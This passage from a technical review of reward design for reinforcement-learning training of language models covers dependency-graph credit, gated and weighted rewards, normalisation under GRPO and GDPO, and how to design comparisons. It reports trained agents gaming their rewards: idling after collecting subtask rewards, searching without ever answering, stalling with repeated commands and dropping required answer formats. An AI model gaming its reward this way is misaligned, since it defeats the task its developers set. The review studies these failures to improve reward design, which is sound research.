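| Discount (λ = 0) | Household, 7B | 98.6% | 95.2% | Ahead in 15 of 15; paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.3 points |
| Branches (graph flattened to a chain) | Shopping, 1.5B | 63.2% | 49.0% | Ahead in 4 of 4 |
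| Step placement (one score per response) | Mathematics, 1.7B | 58.2% | 56.9% | Standard deviations of 1.1 and 0.8 points across ten evaluations each |
| Step placement (one score per response) | Mathematics, 4B | 79.5% | 79.1% | Standard deviations of 1.1 and 0.8 points across 20 and 13 evaluations |

The evaluations in the last column retest the same trained models, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. On the household tasks, other runs of the full method with slightly different settings scored about 89% to 92% within the first 200 steps. A drop to 86% is below that range, so the discount's benefit is plausible. The effect is large given that the rule changes the rewards of only 2% to 12% of attempts.

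A separate sweep on the household tasks gave less clear results. Success was 90.2% with no discount, 94.3% at λ = 0.5, 91.4% at λ = 1 and 84.2% with a hard gate, which removed all credit from dependent steps. The no-discount version scored four points higher than in the first comparison, but the annotator, training length and choice of checkpoint also differed. The hard gate still scored lowest, six points below no discount. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that dependent steps may contain useful work, or that a soft discount tolerates labelling mistakes better, and note that the sweep can't show which explanation is right.

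Flattening the graph into a chain did the most damage, a 14-point drop. The chain puts the requirements in the order the attempt met them, so an error reduces the credit for everything after it. This changed the rewards of only 13% of recorded shopping attempts, but a quarter of those lost more than half their credit. Training variation probably doesn't explain the drop, since a second run with the proper graph scored 63.0%. But both graphs were tested with the 0.3 limit, where even the proper one scored below the 65.9% of GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state but uses no graph. The experiment therefore shows that false dependencies can do serious harm, but gives less evidence about how much true ones help.

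In an earlier trial, the same team gave credit purely by position, rewarding every turn before the first mistake in a failed attempt. This beat GiGPO by 3.2 points on the household tasks, whose requirements already form chains. On the shopping tasks, the task score, which gives partial credit for meeting some of the requirements, fell by 42 points because the agent earned credit for browsing without buying. On questions that required searching, the agent gave no answer in 96% of attempts, and success fell to zero. Part of the problem was rewarding turns that achieved nothing, which a chain of requirements would avoid.

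The mathematics ablation is the cleanest test of credit placement because both versions use the same solutions, graphs and labels. Merging the step credit into one score per response lowered accuracy by 1.3 points at 1.7 billion parameters (p = 0.002) and by an inconclusive 0.4 points at 4 billion. But the untrained models already scored 57.5% and 79.2%, and the full method's small gains over them could be due to chance. The mathematics graphs are also chains, so the experiment doesn't test branching.

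### Building the graph and labelling the steps

There are two main ways to supply the graph. *ViStep-RL* derives its graphs by fixed rules from datasets that people have already annotated, and uses no language model to judge evidence. *StructRL* uses a language model to split each task into subtasks once, before training, then checks in the simulator whether each subtask is complete. Once the graph and the checks exist, both methods can score any number of attempts with almost no extra computation, but they need tasks whose state a program can inspect.

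For free text, a language model usually has to identify the dependencies. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), for example, prompts a model to list each step's direct dependencies, give each a confidence between 0 and 1, and leave out any below 0.3. Using a hard gate would also require deciding which of the remaining dependencies to enforce, since one with a confidence of 0.4 could cancel as much credit as one with a confidence of 1.

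Throughout training, DARS calls a language model once per attempt to label it. On the household tasks, each call reads about 7,000 tokens. Labelling a batch of 128 attempts costs roughly 20 cents, or about $40 over 200 training steps. A training step took 340 to 420 seconds, compared with 270 to 400 for GiGPO, although both methods ran on machines shared with other jobs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 23,500 of the language model's annotations so that labelling could be done locally. Agents trained with the smaller model's labels did at least as well as agents trained with the original ones.

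The labels contain many mistakes. Reviewers checked 54 household annotations, chosen to include difficult cases, and found 34 correct, 12 with a minor error and 8 with a major one. The same annotator also labelled 1,000 failed attempts twice. Its agreement with itself, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.84 for verifying a requirement, 0.68 for breaking one and 0.59 for repairing one. The discount depends on breaks and repairs, which are the least repeatable labels.

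### When the graph is wrong

If an arrow is missing, steps that depend on a mistake can keep their credit. In the four-step rollout that began with 54, leaving out A → C would restore credit to C and D if the checker judged each calculation alone. Adding a false arrow, A → B, would instead remove the rollout's credit for counting the bags correctly.

A labelling mistake on one step also affects the steps that depend on it. False rejections compound under a hard gate, as they do when a whole solution has to pass. If each check wrongly rejects a correct step 5% of the time, a correct step with ten correct ancestors loses its credit 43% of the time. ViStep-RL can use hard gates because its checks follow fixed rules. When a language model does the checking, a soft discount loses less credit. In the baker's graph, one false report that A has failed removes 0.25 of the credit with no gate, 0.62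 with a soft discount at λ = 1, and 0.75 under a hard gate.

The choice of subtasks can matter more than the gate. When a weaker language model wrote the subtasks for *StructRL*, success on the kitchen tasks fell from 49.1% to 45.7%, a larger loss than the 1.3 points from removing the gate. Success peaked at 50.4% with five subtasks per task and fell to 37.6% with 52, below the 40.2% reached with no subtask rewards. Moving the checks slightly earlier, so that a grasp earned its reward before the robot had completed it, lowered success from 50.4% to 47.4%.

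A graph can describe successful solutions accurately without improving training. In the mathematics experiments, DARS normally lets the annotator write a new list of required steps for each attempt. A variant that used the same agreed list for every attempt at a problem was better at separating right from wrong solutions, but it shifted credit in failed attempts towards the end. Training with this variant gave 57.0%, compared with 58.2% for the usual version.

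Even when the prerequisites are correct, an agent may not finish the task. Some robots in *StructRL* collected their subtask rewards and then stood idle until time ran out. In DARS, a search agent trained on graph credit alone eventually made three searches for every question and never answered. With a reward for committing to an answer but no graph credit, the agent answered without searching and scored 24.6%. With both rewards, it scored 41.6%, compared with 39.5% for GiGPO, and led in all three groups of evaluations.

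Before building a dependency graph, a designer can count the steps in a few hundred recorded attempts that pass their own check even though something they depend on is wrong. A prerequisite gate would change the credit for only those steps. If there are few of them, stricter step checks and a reward for changes in progress will achieve nearly the same result without a gate.

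## Setting weights, normalisation and the sharpness of the condition

A gate determines when a reward applies, but its effect on training also depends on the reward weights, how the optimiser normalises the rewards and how abruptly the gate opens. In one experiment, 29% of a model's answers exceeded a length limit under one normalisation and 12% did under another, although the gate and its weight were the same.

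### Normalising the total or each reward

GRPO adds the reward components before normalising the total within the group, which can hide how many checks a rollout passed. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show this in *GDPO* with groups of two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the baker's step and answer rewards have equal weights, a group with a clean solution and an early error has totals of 2 and 0, while a group with a lucky answer and an early error has totals of 1 and 0. GRPO turns both pairs into +1 and −1, so a rollout that passes both checks gets the same +1 as a rollout that passes one.

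GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. In the first group, the clean solution gets +1 for the step and +1 for the answer, so the advantages are +2 and −2. In the second group, both rollouts fail the step check, so it contributes nothing and the advantages are +1 and −1. Liu and colleagues use a slightly different standard deviation, which gives ±1.41 instead of ±2 and ±0.71 instead of ±1. A final normalisation across the whole batch preserves this two-to-one ratio.

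Normalising each reward separately doesn't break every tie. A plain-language summary of *GDPO* describes the problem as an accurate but wordy response getting the same score as a brief but wrong one. In a group of those two, each response gets +1 for one reward and −1 for the other, so GDPO also gives both a total of zero. The normalised scores also cancel exactly for three rollouts that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, although the paper claims a signal in this case. Unequal weights would break these ties under either method.

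GDPO does change how much each reward counts in each group. If a share p of the group earns a pass-or-fail reward, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and normalisation sets the gap between passing and failing to 1/√(p(1 − p)). The gap is 2 when half the rollouts pass and about 3 when only one in eight does. The table applies this formula to the baker's original group of eight, before the batch step, so only the ratios within a column matter.

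| Rollout (number in group) | s + y, total normalised | s and y, normalised separately | y and s·y, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean solution (1) | +1.89 | +2.73 | +4.38 |
| Lucky answer (1) | +0.38 | +0.73 | +1.35 |
| Late slip (3) | +0.38 | +0.42 | −0.96 |
| Early error (3) | −1.13 | −1.58 | −0.96 |

In the middle column, the lucky answer moves ahead of the late slip because right answers are rarer than right steps. But a correct step adds 2 whether the answer is right or wrong, so separate normalisation is a weighted sum whose weights vary by group. Only the last column makes the step reward conditional on the answer, because it multiplies s by y before normalising. Multiplying after normalising would give every early error a positive product, since both its normalised scores are negative.

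Liu and colleagues apply the weights after normalisation, since the division would otherwise cancel them.

On a tool-calling task, GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted responses from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the right format. The reward ranges probably contributed to this, since correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1. Without the division, groups whose responses differed only in format produced weak updates. A GRPO baseline with both rewards on the same scale would have shown how much of GDPO's gain came from correcting that mismatch.

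Verma tried a similar scheme on the search agent with five reward parts, in four variants, and none beat normalising the total. Verma suggests that the parts were correlated, so their separate signals partly cancelled. The evidence is weak because one variant crashed, another ran out of memory around step 213, and the later variants also changed the rewards. Another possible cause is that separate normalisation magnifies trivial differences. If a search penalty varies by only 0.01 within a group, normalisation gives it as much influence as the answer score unless its weight is small.

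### Why a smaller weight may change nothing

Liu and colleagues also tested whether weights can make a model put accuracy ahead of brevity. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. In the gated runs, a short response earned the length reward only if its answer was right. Each cell shows AIME accuracy, then the share of overlong responses.

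| Length weight | Sum, GRPO | Sum, GDPO | Gate, GRPO | Gate, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Halving the length weight in the sum hardly changed the model's behaviour, but gating at full weight raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. It also raised the share of overlong responses from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO. Before training, the model scored 55.4% and exceeded the length limit 85.6% of the time, so every ungated run made responses shorter but less accurate.

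Liu and colleagues attribute the flat response to the model maximising the easier reward first, whatever its weight. GRPO's normalisation may also contribute. Suppose all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong and four are overlong. The short answers earn the length weight and the long ones earn nothing. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation then gives advantages of +0.58 and −1.73, whatever the weight. A smaller weight therefore doesn't reduce the pressure to be brief on problems the model is failing, where longer reasoning might help most. Gating the length reward on correctness removes that pressure, because wrong answers can't earn it.

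GDPO applies its weights after normalising, so the same explanation doesn't apply to it. But it penalises rare failures heavily. If one response in 16 is overlong, its normalised length score is −3.87. When half the group is right, a right answer gets only +1 for correctness, so a right but overlong answer has a negative total if the length weight is above about 0.26. That fits the results, in which overlong responses became noticeably more common only at a length weight of 0.25.

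The gate's advantage over the sum is less clear than it looks from the first row. With GRPO, the sum at a weight of 0.25 matched the 53.3% accuracy of the gate at full weight, with far fewer overlong responses. The gate did reach higher accuracies than any sum in the sweep, but with longer responses. A sum with a length weight of 0.1 or 0.03 might have done the same, but Liu and colleagues didn't test one. A three-point difference on the AIME is about one problem, although they averaged 16 attempts at each.

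Length is a property of the whole response, and keeping the response short can conflict with getting the answer right, whereas a correct step usually helps. The experiment is therefore useful for choosing between weights and gates, but of little use for deciding how to assign credit to steps.

Some components don't need a gate. In a programming experiment, Liu and colleagues added an ungated reward for code that runs without errors. With GRPO, the share of faulty programs on one benchmark, CodeContests, fell from 14.1% to 3.9%, and the average share of tests passed rose from 63.2% to 65.6%. A program that passes every test also runs without errors, so this reward can only distinguish among failed programs and would have been useless if gated on success.

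### When a right answer loses probability

The right but overlong answer is an example of a wider problem with sums. Let b be the weight of a right answer, p the share of right answers in the group, a_i the total of rollout i's other rewards and ā the group average of those totals. A right rollout gets a negative advantage when

ā − a_i > b(1 − p)

With b = 1, a right answer is penalised if its other rewards fall short of the group's average by more than 0.5 when half the group is right, or by more than 0.125 when seven of eight are. So a fixed set of weights penalises more right answers as the model improves.

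*GDEPO* states a different condition, that the right rollouts' average reward must be below the group's, and presents it as necessary and sufficient. It is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a group has a clean solution, a lucky answer and two late slips, with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 1 under s + y. The two right answers average 1.5, above the group mean of 1.25, yet the lucky answer gets a normalised advantage of −0.58.

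Whether that is a fault depends on what the other rewards measure. *GDEPO* concerns formal proofs, where a proof assistant has already confirmed every step and the other rewards favour brevity and discourage repetition. A valid proof shouldn't become less likely because it is long. But a designer who distrusts correct answers reached by luck may want this effect.

On problems with a low pass rate, the method's remedy is to let correctness alone determine the sign of the advantage. It rescales the other rewards within each group to a score e between 0 and 1, then gives a right proof an advantage of e and a wrong one −(1 − e). If y is 1 for a right proof and 0 for a wrong one, the advantage is y + e − 1 in both cases, so the remedy is still a weighted sum, with a fixed baseline of 1 in place of the group mean. Brevity still adds as much to a wrong proof's advantage as to a right one's. The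 right proof with the lowest e in its group can get an advantage of exactly zero, although the paper says right proofs get a positive signal.

In tests with an 8-billion-parameter prover, adding the brevity and repetition rewards to ordinary GRPO cut the number of PutnamBench problems solved from 27 to 24 out of 644, while the prover trained with the remedy solved 31. These are averages of ten runs, but the comparison is biased towards the remedy. In the ordinary version, the two extra rewards together could change the total reward by twice as much as correctness could, and smaller weights might have prevented the drop. The training mix for the remedy also had 30% hard problems, against 20% for the GRPO versions.

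### Gates in order of priority

Long software tasks tend to have several levels of success, and a designer has to choose which one must be reached before intermediate steps are rewarded. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in code repositories within 15 turns. The outcome reward is −2 if the model never submits, −1 if it submits no changes, 0 if its changes fail the tests and 10 if they pass. Each turn can also earn up to 0.4 for valid formatting, a working tool call and the choice of tool.

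Gated Reward Accumulation ranks the rewards by priority. The rewards for individual turns count only if the outcome is at least 0, and the two tool rewards count only if the format is valid.

If the rewards are added without the gate, an attempt with 15 valid commands and no submission earns 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4, while an attempt that submits a failed fix after five turns earns 2. With the gate, the first attempt earns −2 and the second still earns 2. Models trained on the plain sum learned to stall, often repeating a text-search command until they ran out of turns. Over 100 training steps, the share of attempts that ended in a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems.

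With the gate, the submission rate rose to 93.8% after 75 steps, then fell to 80.6% by step 100. The share of problems solved stayed at 0.2% throughout. On a second benchmark, based on crashes in the Linux kernel, the submission rate rose from 22% to 86%, but the model solved no problems. The share of SWE-bench submissions that contained any change fell from 41% before reinforcement learning to 24% at step 75. The gate prevented the collapse and taught the model to finish, but there is no sign that it taught it to fix bugs.

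Sun and colleagues also varied the outcome required to open the gate. Without any gate, training collapsed after 75 steps. The model improved more slowly when the gate required a solved problem than when it required only a submission. This may be because solved problems were rare at the start. If every task had the average starting rate, a group of eight attempts would include at least one solved problem 2% of the time, compared with 83% for a submission with changes and 99% for any submission.

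The published formula cancels the turn rewards when the outcome is less than or equal to the threshold, whereas the version in the description and the ablation cancels them only when the outcome is below it. A failed fix scores exactly 0, which is also the threshold, so nearly every attempt would lose its turn rewards under the formula as printed.

### Hard gates, soft gates and products

When the answer score is 0 or 1, a hard gate and a product are the same thing. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) prove this for length penalties in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. If S is a factor that shrinks with length, then

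y·S = y + y·(S − 1)

The right-hand side is the answer reward with a length penalty that applies only to correct answers. The two rules differ when the answer has a graded score q, such as word overlap or a reward model's rating. The table shows how much of a step bonus a rollout receives under four gates, including the smooth one that Verma uses.

| Answer score q | Hard gate at 0.5 | Product | Verma's smooth gate | Soft gate with a floor of 0.25 |
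|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |

With the hard gate, a difference of 0.02 in the answer score can determine whether a rollout gets the whole bonus or none of it. If the grader is accurate only to within a few hundredths, random grading error determines the outcome for many rollouts.

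A hard gate on a penalty can reverse the ranking of responses. Suppose a long response loses 0.25 only if its answer scores at least 0.5. A long response that scores 0.51 then ends up with 0.26, while one that scores 0.49 loses nothing. Multiplying both scores by 0.75 instead gives about 0.38 and 0.37, which keeps them in order.

Li and colleagues compared a multiplier with a penalty on chat models, where a reward model grades each response. They converted their multiplier into an equivalent penalty and applied it only above a threshold. With the penalty, at every threshold they tried, the model earned less reward than with ordinary GRPO and wrote shorter responses than the base model. With the multiplier, it matched GRPO's reward. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the multiplier scored 92.8 with 1,178 tokens per response, compared with 90.6 and 2,343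 tokens for GRPO.

The multiplier in the chat runs had a large effect, although it reduced the reward of an average-length response by only about 0.13%. A plausible reason is that many responses to the same prompt had almost equal scores, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnified the reward differences caused by length. The nominal size of a penalty can therefore be a poor guide to its effect in training.

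Fan and colleagues, working on programming, and Tu and colleagues, working on proofs, both found weak evidence in favour of hard gates over soft ones. A product makes sense when a higher partial score means a better answer. A hard gate is safer if a program that passes half its tests is useless, or if the step scorer is easy to exploit.

A smooth gate can help by ranking partly right answers that a hard gate would score the same. Verma defends it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that can't explain any benefit, since GRPO uses the reward only as a number and never differentiates it.

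Verma's ablations offer limited support. Without the gate, the agent survived but did worse, and holding the gate constant was the worst of the four changes to the reward or training method. Verma describes these results without giving scores. The tests that removed one reward part at a time were incomplete. The run without grounding ran out of memory around step 618, the run without the search cost stopped near step 250, and the run without the repetition penalty had not started. Two evaluations of the main gated model also disagree, at 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the difference. The size of the gate's benefit is therefore unknown.

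Smoothness doesn't help when the model almost never succeeds at first. If word overlap with the true answer is zero on nearly every rollout, both gates stay shut and the model learns nothing from either reward. Verma calls this a cold start and recommends training on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems before adding the gate. A soft gate with a floor would keep the step credit, but GRPO cancels the discount in groups where every answer is wrong, so on the hardest problems it would be equivalent to having no gate.

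### An order for tuning

The designer sets normalisation first, because changing it later alters the effective weight of every component. The designer can put all the rewards on the same range, then log each reward's standard deviation within groups and the share of groups in which it is the only reward that varies. In those groups, its weight has no effect under GRPO.

The next step is to try a weighted sum at several widely spaced weights, such as 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03, because a sweep from 1 to 0.5 can miss the range in which the model's behaviour changes. If none of these weights gives an acceptable balance, the next thing to try is a gate.

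The gate should open at a level of success that the model already reaches fairly often. With a pass rate of 25%, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one pass 90% of the time, but with a pass rate of 5%, only 34% of the time. The designer can start with a lower requirement, such as submitting a fix, and raise it as the pass rate improves. Pass-or-fail answers have no sharpness to tune unless the gate has a floor. For graded answers, the product is a reasonable default.

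The size of the bonus comes last. The condition under which Ding and colleagues' penalty pushes a flawed right answer below the group mean also sets a limit here. For the rule b·y + c·s·y, it becomes

c/b > (1 − p) / (p·m)

where p is the share of right answers in the group and m is the share of those that pass the step check. With m = 0.8, the bonus has to exceed 1.25 times the answer's weight to do this when half the answers are right, but only 0.14 times when 90% are. If the step check often rejects sound solutions, the designer should keep c/b below this limit and reduce it as accuracy rises.

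Li and colleagues use a short trial to set their length penalty. They choose the largest strength at which a top-scoring response of average length keeps a non-negative advantage in at least 99.9% of cases. For mathematics, the trial gave a strength of 0.33, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 45.2% on the 2024 AIME. Tripling the strength cut the score to 34.9%, while a strength of 0.1 gave 43.2% and responses 28% longer. The same trial would work for a step bonus, where the designer would count how often right answers get negative advantages. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every answer is right, but a designer who trusts the step check can keep them to refine the reasoning.

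## Designing a comparison that isolates the condition

Suppose a model trained on y + 0.5·s·y, where y is the outcome reward and s is a step checker's score, gets 3 points more of the test questions right than a model trained on y alone. The gate, which gives the step bonus only when the answer is correct, may not be the cause. The gated model learned from a step checker that the other never used, and a plain bonus for correct steps might have done as well. Comparing the gate with that plain bonus gives both models the same checker, but the gated model then receives a smaller total bonus, and its rewards have a different spread, which changes the advantages after normalisation. Many comparisons also change which tokens receive the credit, or how much computation each method uses.

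A difference in computation alone can reverse the result of a comparison. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored steps by sampling four continuations from each of five points in a solution. After equal numbers of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was 1.5 points ahead of one trained on final answers. But the continuations made up 91% of the generated tokens. With equal tokens, the step-scored model received 50 updates while the other received 584, and it finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it was 7.8 points behind. A rule that compares 48 with a reference value takes almost no computation, but a gate can still make responses longer or shorter. The team should therefore stop every run at the same token budget and also report training time.

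### How a gate changes the size of a bonus

Suppose a model's attempts at a typical problem divide like this:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right step | 18% | 42% |
| Wrong step | 2% | 38% |

An ungated bonus goes to 60% of rollouts and a gated one to 18%, so at the same weight the gated model receives only 30% as much total bonus. If the gated model does better, the smaller total may be the only reason. The weight had a large effect in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, where three sums with different weights scored 49.3%, 57.4% and 61.1% on the same test. A gated reward that scored 58% would beat the first sum by 8.7 points but trail the last by 3.1.

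For GRPO, the gated bonus should be scaled to match the spread of the ungated one, because subtracting the group mean removes the average bonus. Per unit of bonus, the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49, without the gate and √(0.18 × 0.82), or 0.38, with it, so matching the spread takes a factor of 1.28. This raises a gated bonus of 0.5 to 0.64. Matching the average instead would take a factor of 3.33 and raise the bonus to 1.67, which is more than the reward for the answer itself.

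Even with the spread matched, the gate does something else. Its bonus goes only to right answers, so it also increases the weight on being right. The weighted sum that comes closest to the gated bonus, by least squares over the four results in the table, is

s·y ≈ 0.08·s + 0.87·y + constant

The reward y + 0.5·s·y is therefore close to the sum 1.43·y + 0.04·s, which reproduces 89% of the variance in the gated bonus. The two rewards differ noticeably only for lucky answers, which make up 2% of the rollouts and get 1 from the gated reward and about 1.41 from the sum. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the overall scale, so the step weight is about 0.03 relative to y. Comparing y + 0.5·s·y with y + 0.5·s is thus mostly a comparison of a small step weight with a large one.

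### The arms

Seven versions of the reward separate these explanations. They use the same starting model, problems, checker and token budget.

| Arm | Reward | What the gated arm's lead over it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | y | The step check and the gate together help |
| Equal-weight sum | y + 0.5·s | Withholding the bonus from wrong answers helps, at this weight |
| Tuned sum | y + λ·s | No weight in the sweep does as well as the gate |
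| Gated | y + 0.5·s·y | – |
| Gated, rescaled | y + 0.64·s·y | A larger bonus is worse, so size matters |
| Random gate | y + 0.5·s·g | It matters which rollouts get the bonus |
| Reversed gate | y + 0.5·s·(1 − y) | Steps in right answers are the better ones to reward |

The condition itself deserves credit only if the gated arm beats both the tuned sum and the random gate. If it beats only the random gate, the improvement could come from the extra weight that gating puts on right answers, which the random gate doesn't add.

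Four of the arms also form a factorial experiment. The ungated bonus, s, is the sum of the gated bonus, s·y, and the reversed bonus, s·(1 − y). The outcome-only arm has neither bonus, the gated and reversed arms have one each, and the equal-weight sum arm has both. The team can therefore estimate the effects of rewarding steps in right answers and in wrong answers separately, and check whether the two effects are additive.

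**The tuned sum** should be tried with a wide range of weights, say λ = 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.03, because the weight that most closely matches a gate may be very small. The gate should get the same number of trial weights, and the team should choose among the weights using separate validation questions. The team should also try different learning rates. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Singh and colleagues raised the baseline's score by 1.9 points by doubling its learning rate, as much as they gained from choosing training problems of suitable difficulty. If the team uses a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the size of the bonus also changes the size of the updates, much as a learning rate does.

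**The random gate** has to open as often as the real one, and on the same problems. In each group, the team counts the k rollouts for which the real gate would open, then gives the bonus to k rollouts drawn at random from those with a correct step. In the baker's group of eight, only the clean solution gets the gated bonus. The random gate gives that bonus to one of the four rollouts that reached 48, so three times out of four it goes to a rollout with a late slip. The checker and the total bonus are the same under both gates, but under the random gate, which of these rollouts get the bonus doesn't depend on their final answers.

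Opening the gate by an independent coin toss is simpler but changes more. If each correct step had a 30% chance of opening the gate, the gate would also open in groups where every answer is wrong, and would give a learning signal there that the real gate doesn't. Experiments on other questions have used similar matching. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) pairs each model with a twin that receives the same reward in each episode, regardless of its own answers. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a reward for looking at the right part of an image with one for looking at a random region of equal area.

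Random controls matter because training on random rewards can raise scores. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards improved one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 21.4 points on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards, while Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports different outcomes for two checkpoints of the same OLMo model trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. A team should therefore repeat at least the gated, tuned and random arms on a model from another family.

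### Crossing the arms with credit placement

Each arm with a step bonus should run once with the bonus spread over the whole response and once with the bonus on the step's own tokens. It is easy to change the normalisation by accident here. One way to avoid this is to split the ordinary advantage into two parts with the same denominator. If B is the step bonus, then

A = (y − ȳ)/σ + (B − B̄)/σ

where ȳ and B̄ are group averages and σ is the standard deviation of the total reward. With whole-response credit, every token gets both parts. With step-level credit, every token gets the answer part, but only the step's tokens get the bonus part.

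Suppose a group has one clean solution, one lucky answer, one late slip and one early error, and the reward is y + 0.5·s·y. Whole-response credit gives both steps of the clean solution +1.35, while step-level credit gives +1.35 to its multiplication and +0.77 to its subtraction. Step-level credit applies the bonus to only half the tokens, so the bonus has about half the total effect. An extra run with the bonus part of the step-level credit doubled would show whether a difference comes from the placement or from the smaller update. *ViStep-RL* crossed reward with placement, but its action-level version updated at most four actions per attempt and its whole-attempt version updated all of them, so the amount of training changed along with the placement.

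Later processing can undo a gate. Singh and colleagues point out that masking some tokens and then centring the credit within each response redistributes credit to the unmasked tokens. Suppose three equally long steps would each get +1, and the gate sets the first to zero. After centring, the credits are −0.67, +0.33 and +0.33, so the step that was supposed to get no credit is penalised. The team should log the values used in the loss as well as the reward.

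### Tasks with known intermediate answers

Several kinds of task allow an exact check of each step, which removes one source of doubt. Xie and colleagues used logic puzzles, which get harder with more characters, and questions that require several facts. Arithmetic chains like the baker's problem are even easier to generate, and newly generated problems cannot have appeared in the model's earlier training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives such overlap with training data as an explanation for unreliable reinforcement learning results on older benchmarks.

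In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task where a program can classify every step. Rules replace one letter with several, such as b with dff, and the model has to work back from a long string to a single letter. Their models also learned valid shortcuts. If ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, then a model can contract bae straight to a, although no single rule allows it. A checker that accepted only the listed rules would reject that step, so the check should test whether a step follows from the rules.

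The team can then vary three properties of the task:

- **Success rate.** Longer chains are harder. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the model gets 59% of five-step problems right and 12% of twenty-step problems.
- **Coupling between step and answer.** If the question asks how many rolls are left, a wrong multiplication rarely leads to the right number. If it asks whether more than 25 are left, the early error that ends at 34 gives the right answer, "yes". Lucky answers then become common, and the gate has something to act on.
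- **Checker error.** The team can start from the exact check and corrupt it deliberately during training, while scoring every test with the exact version.

Random and persistent errors in the verdicts are worth separating. Random errors flip the verdict on a few rollouts each time, while a persistent error accepts the same false step, such as 6 × 8 = 46, whenever it appears. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied persistent errors in programming tests and argues that they don't average out as random ones do, because each consistently rewards one particular mistake.

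The answer check should be strict from the start. Some of the models that Singh and colleagues trained gradually stopped boxing their answers when the checker also accepted answers outside the required box. This drift can bias a comparison towards either arm. A strict checker removed the problem without lowering accuracy.

### Predictions to write down first

If a gate helps in one setting and does nothing in another, the result is informative only if the team expected the difference. The theory and experiments so far suggest these predictions for whole-response credit. "Lucky" is the share of correct responses that contain a wrong step, where "correct" means the final answer is right.

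| Success rate | Lucky | Step checker | Gate against outcome only | Gate against tuned sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | Exact | Ahead on sound answers | Ahead on sound answers |
| 40% | 0% | Exact | Same, since s·y = y | No better |
| 2% | 25% | Exact | Almost the same | Behind, since the gate rarely opens |
| 95% | 25% | Exact | Ahead on sound answers | Same, since s·y = s in all-right groups |
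| 40% | 25% | Always accepts one false step | Slightly ahead | Further ahead, since the sum also rewards that step in wrong answers |
| 40% | 25% | Always rejects one valid method | Behind on that method | Same |

The plan also has to define "ahead" and "same". For example, the gate is ahead if the 95% interval for the difference lies above zero, and the same if the 90% interval lies between −3 and 3 points. A wide interval around zero supports neither conclusion. Setting a margin can make a null result useful, as in Zhang's experiment. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with two different sets of tests, and set a margin of 1.5 points in advance. The stricter tests led by 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75, so any average benefit was smaller than the margin.

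At every evaluation, the team should record:

- answer accuracy
- step accuracy
- the share of responses with both right
- the average step score of wrong answers
- the share of groups that give no signal

Before training, the team has to choose answer accuracy as its main measure if it only wants correct answers, or the share of responses with both the reasoning steps and the final answer right if it also wants sound reasoning. It should also fix the token count at which it will measure the results, instead of picking the best checkpoint afterwards.

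### How many test questions

Suppose the gate raises accuracy from 40% to 43%, and each arm answers its own random set of questions. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.43 × 0.57) / 0.03²

This comes to about 4,200 questions per arm. With 500, the smallest difference the comparison could detect equally reliably would be nearly 9 points.

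Giving both arms the same questions reduces the number, because only the questions on which they disagree carry information. If exactly one arm is right on a share D of the questions, the requirement is roughly

n = 7.85 × D / 0.03²

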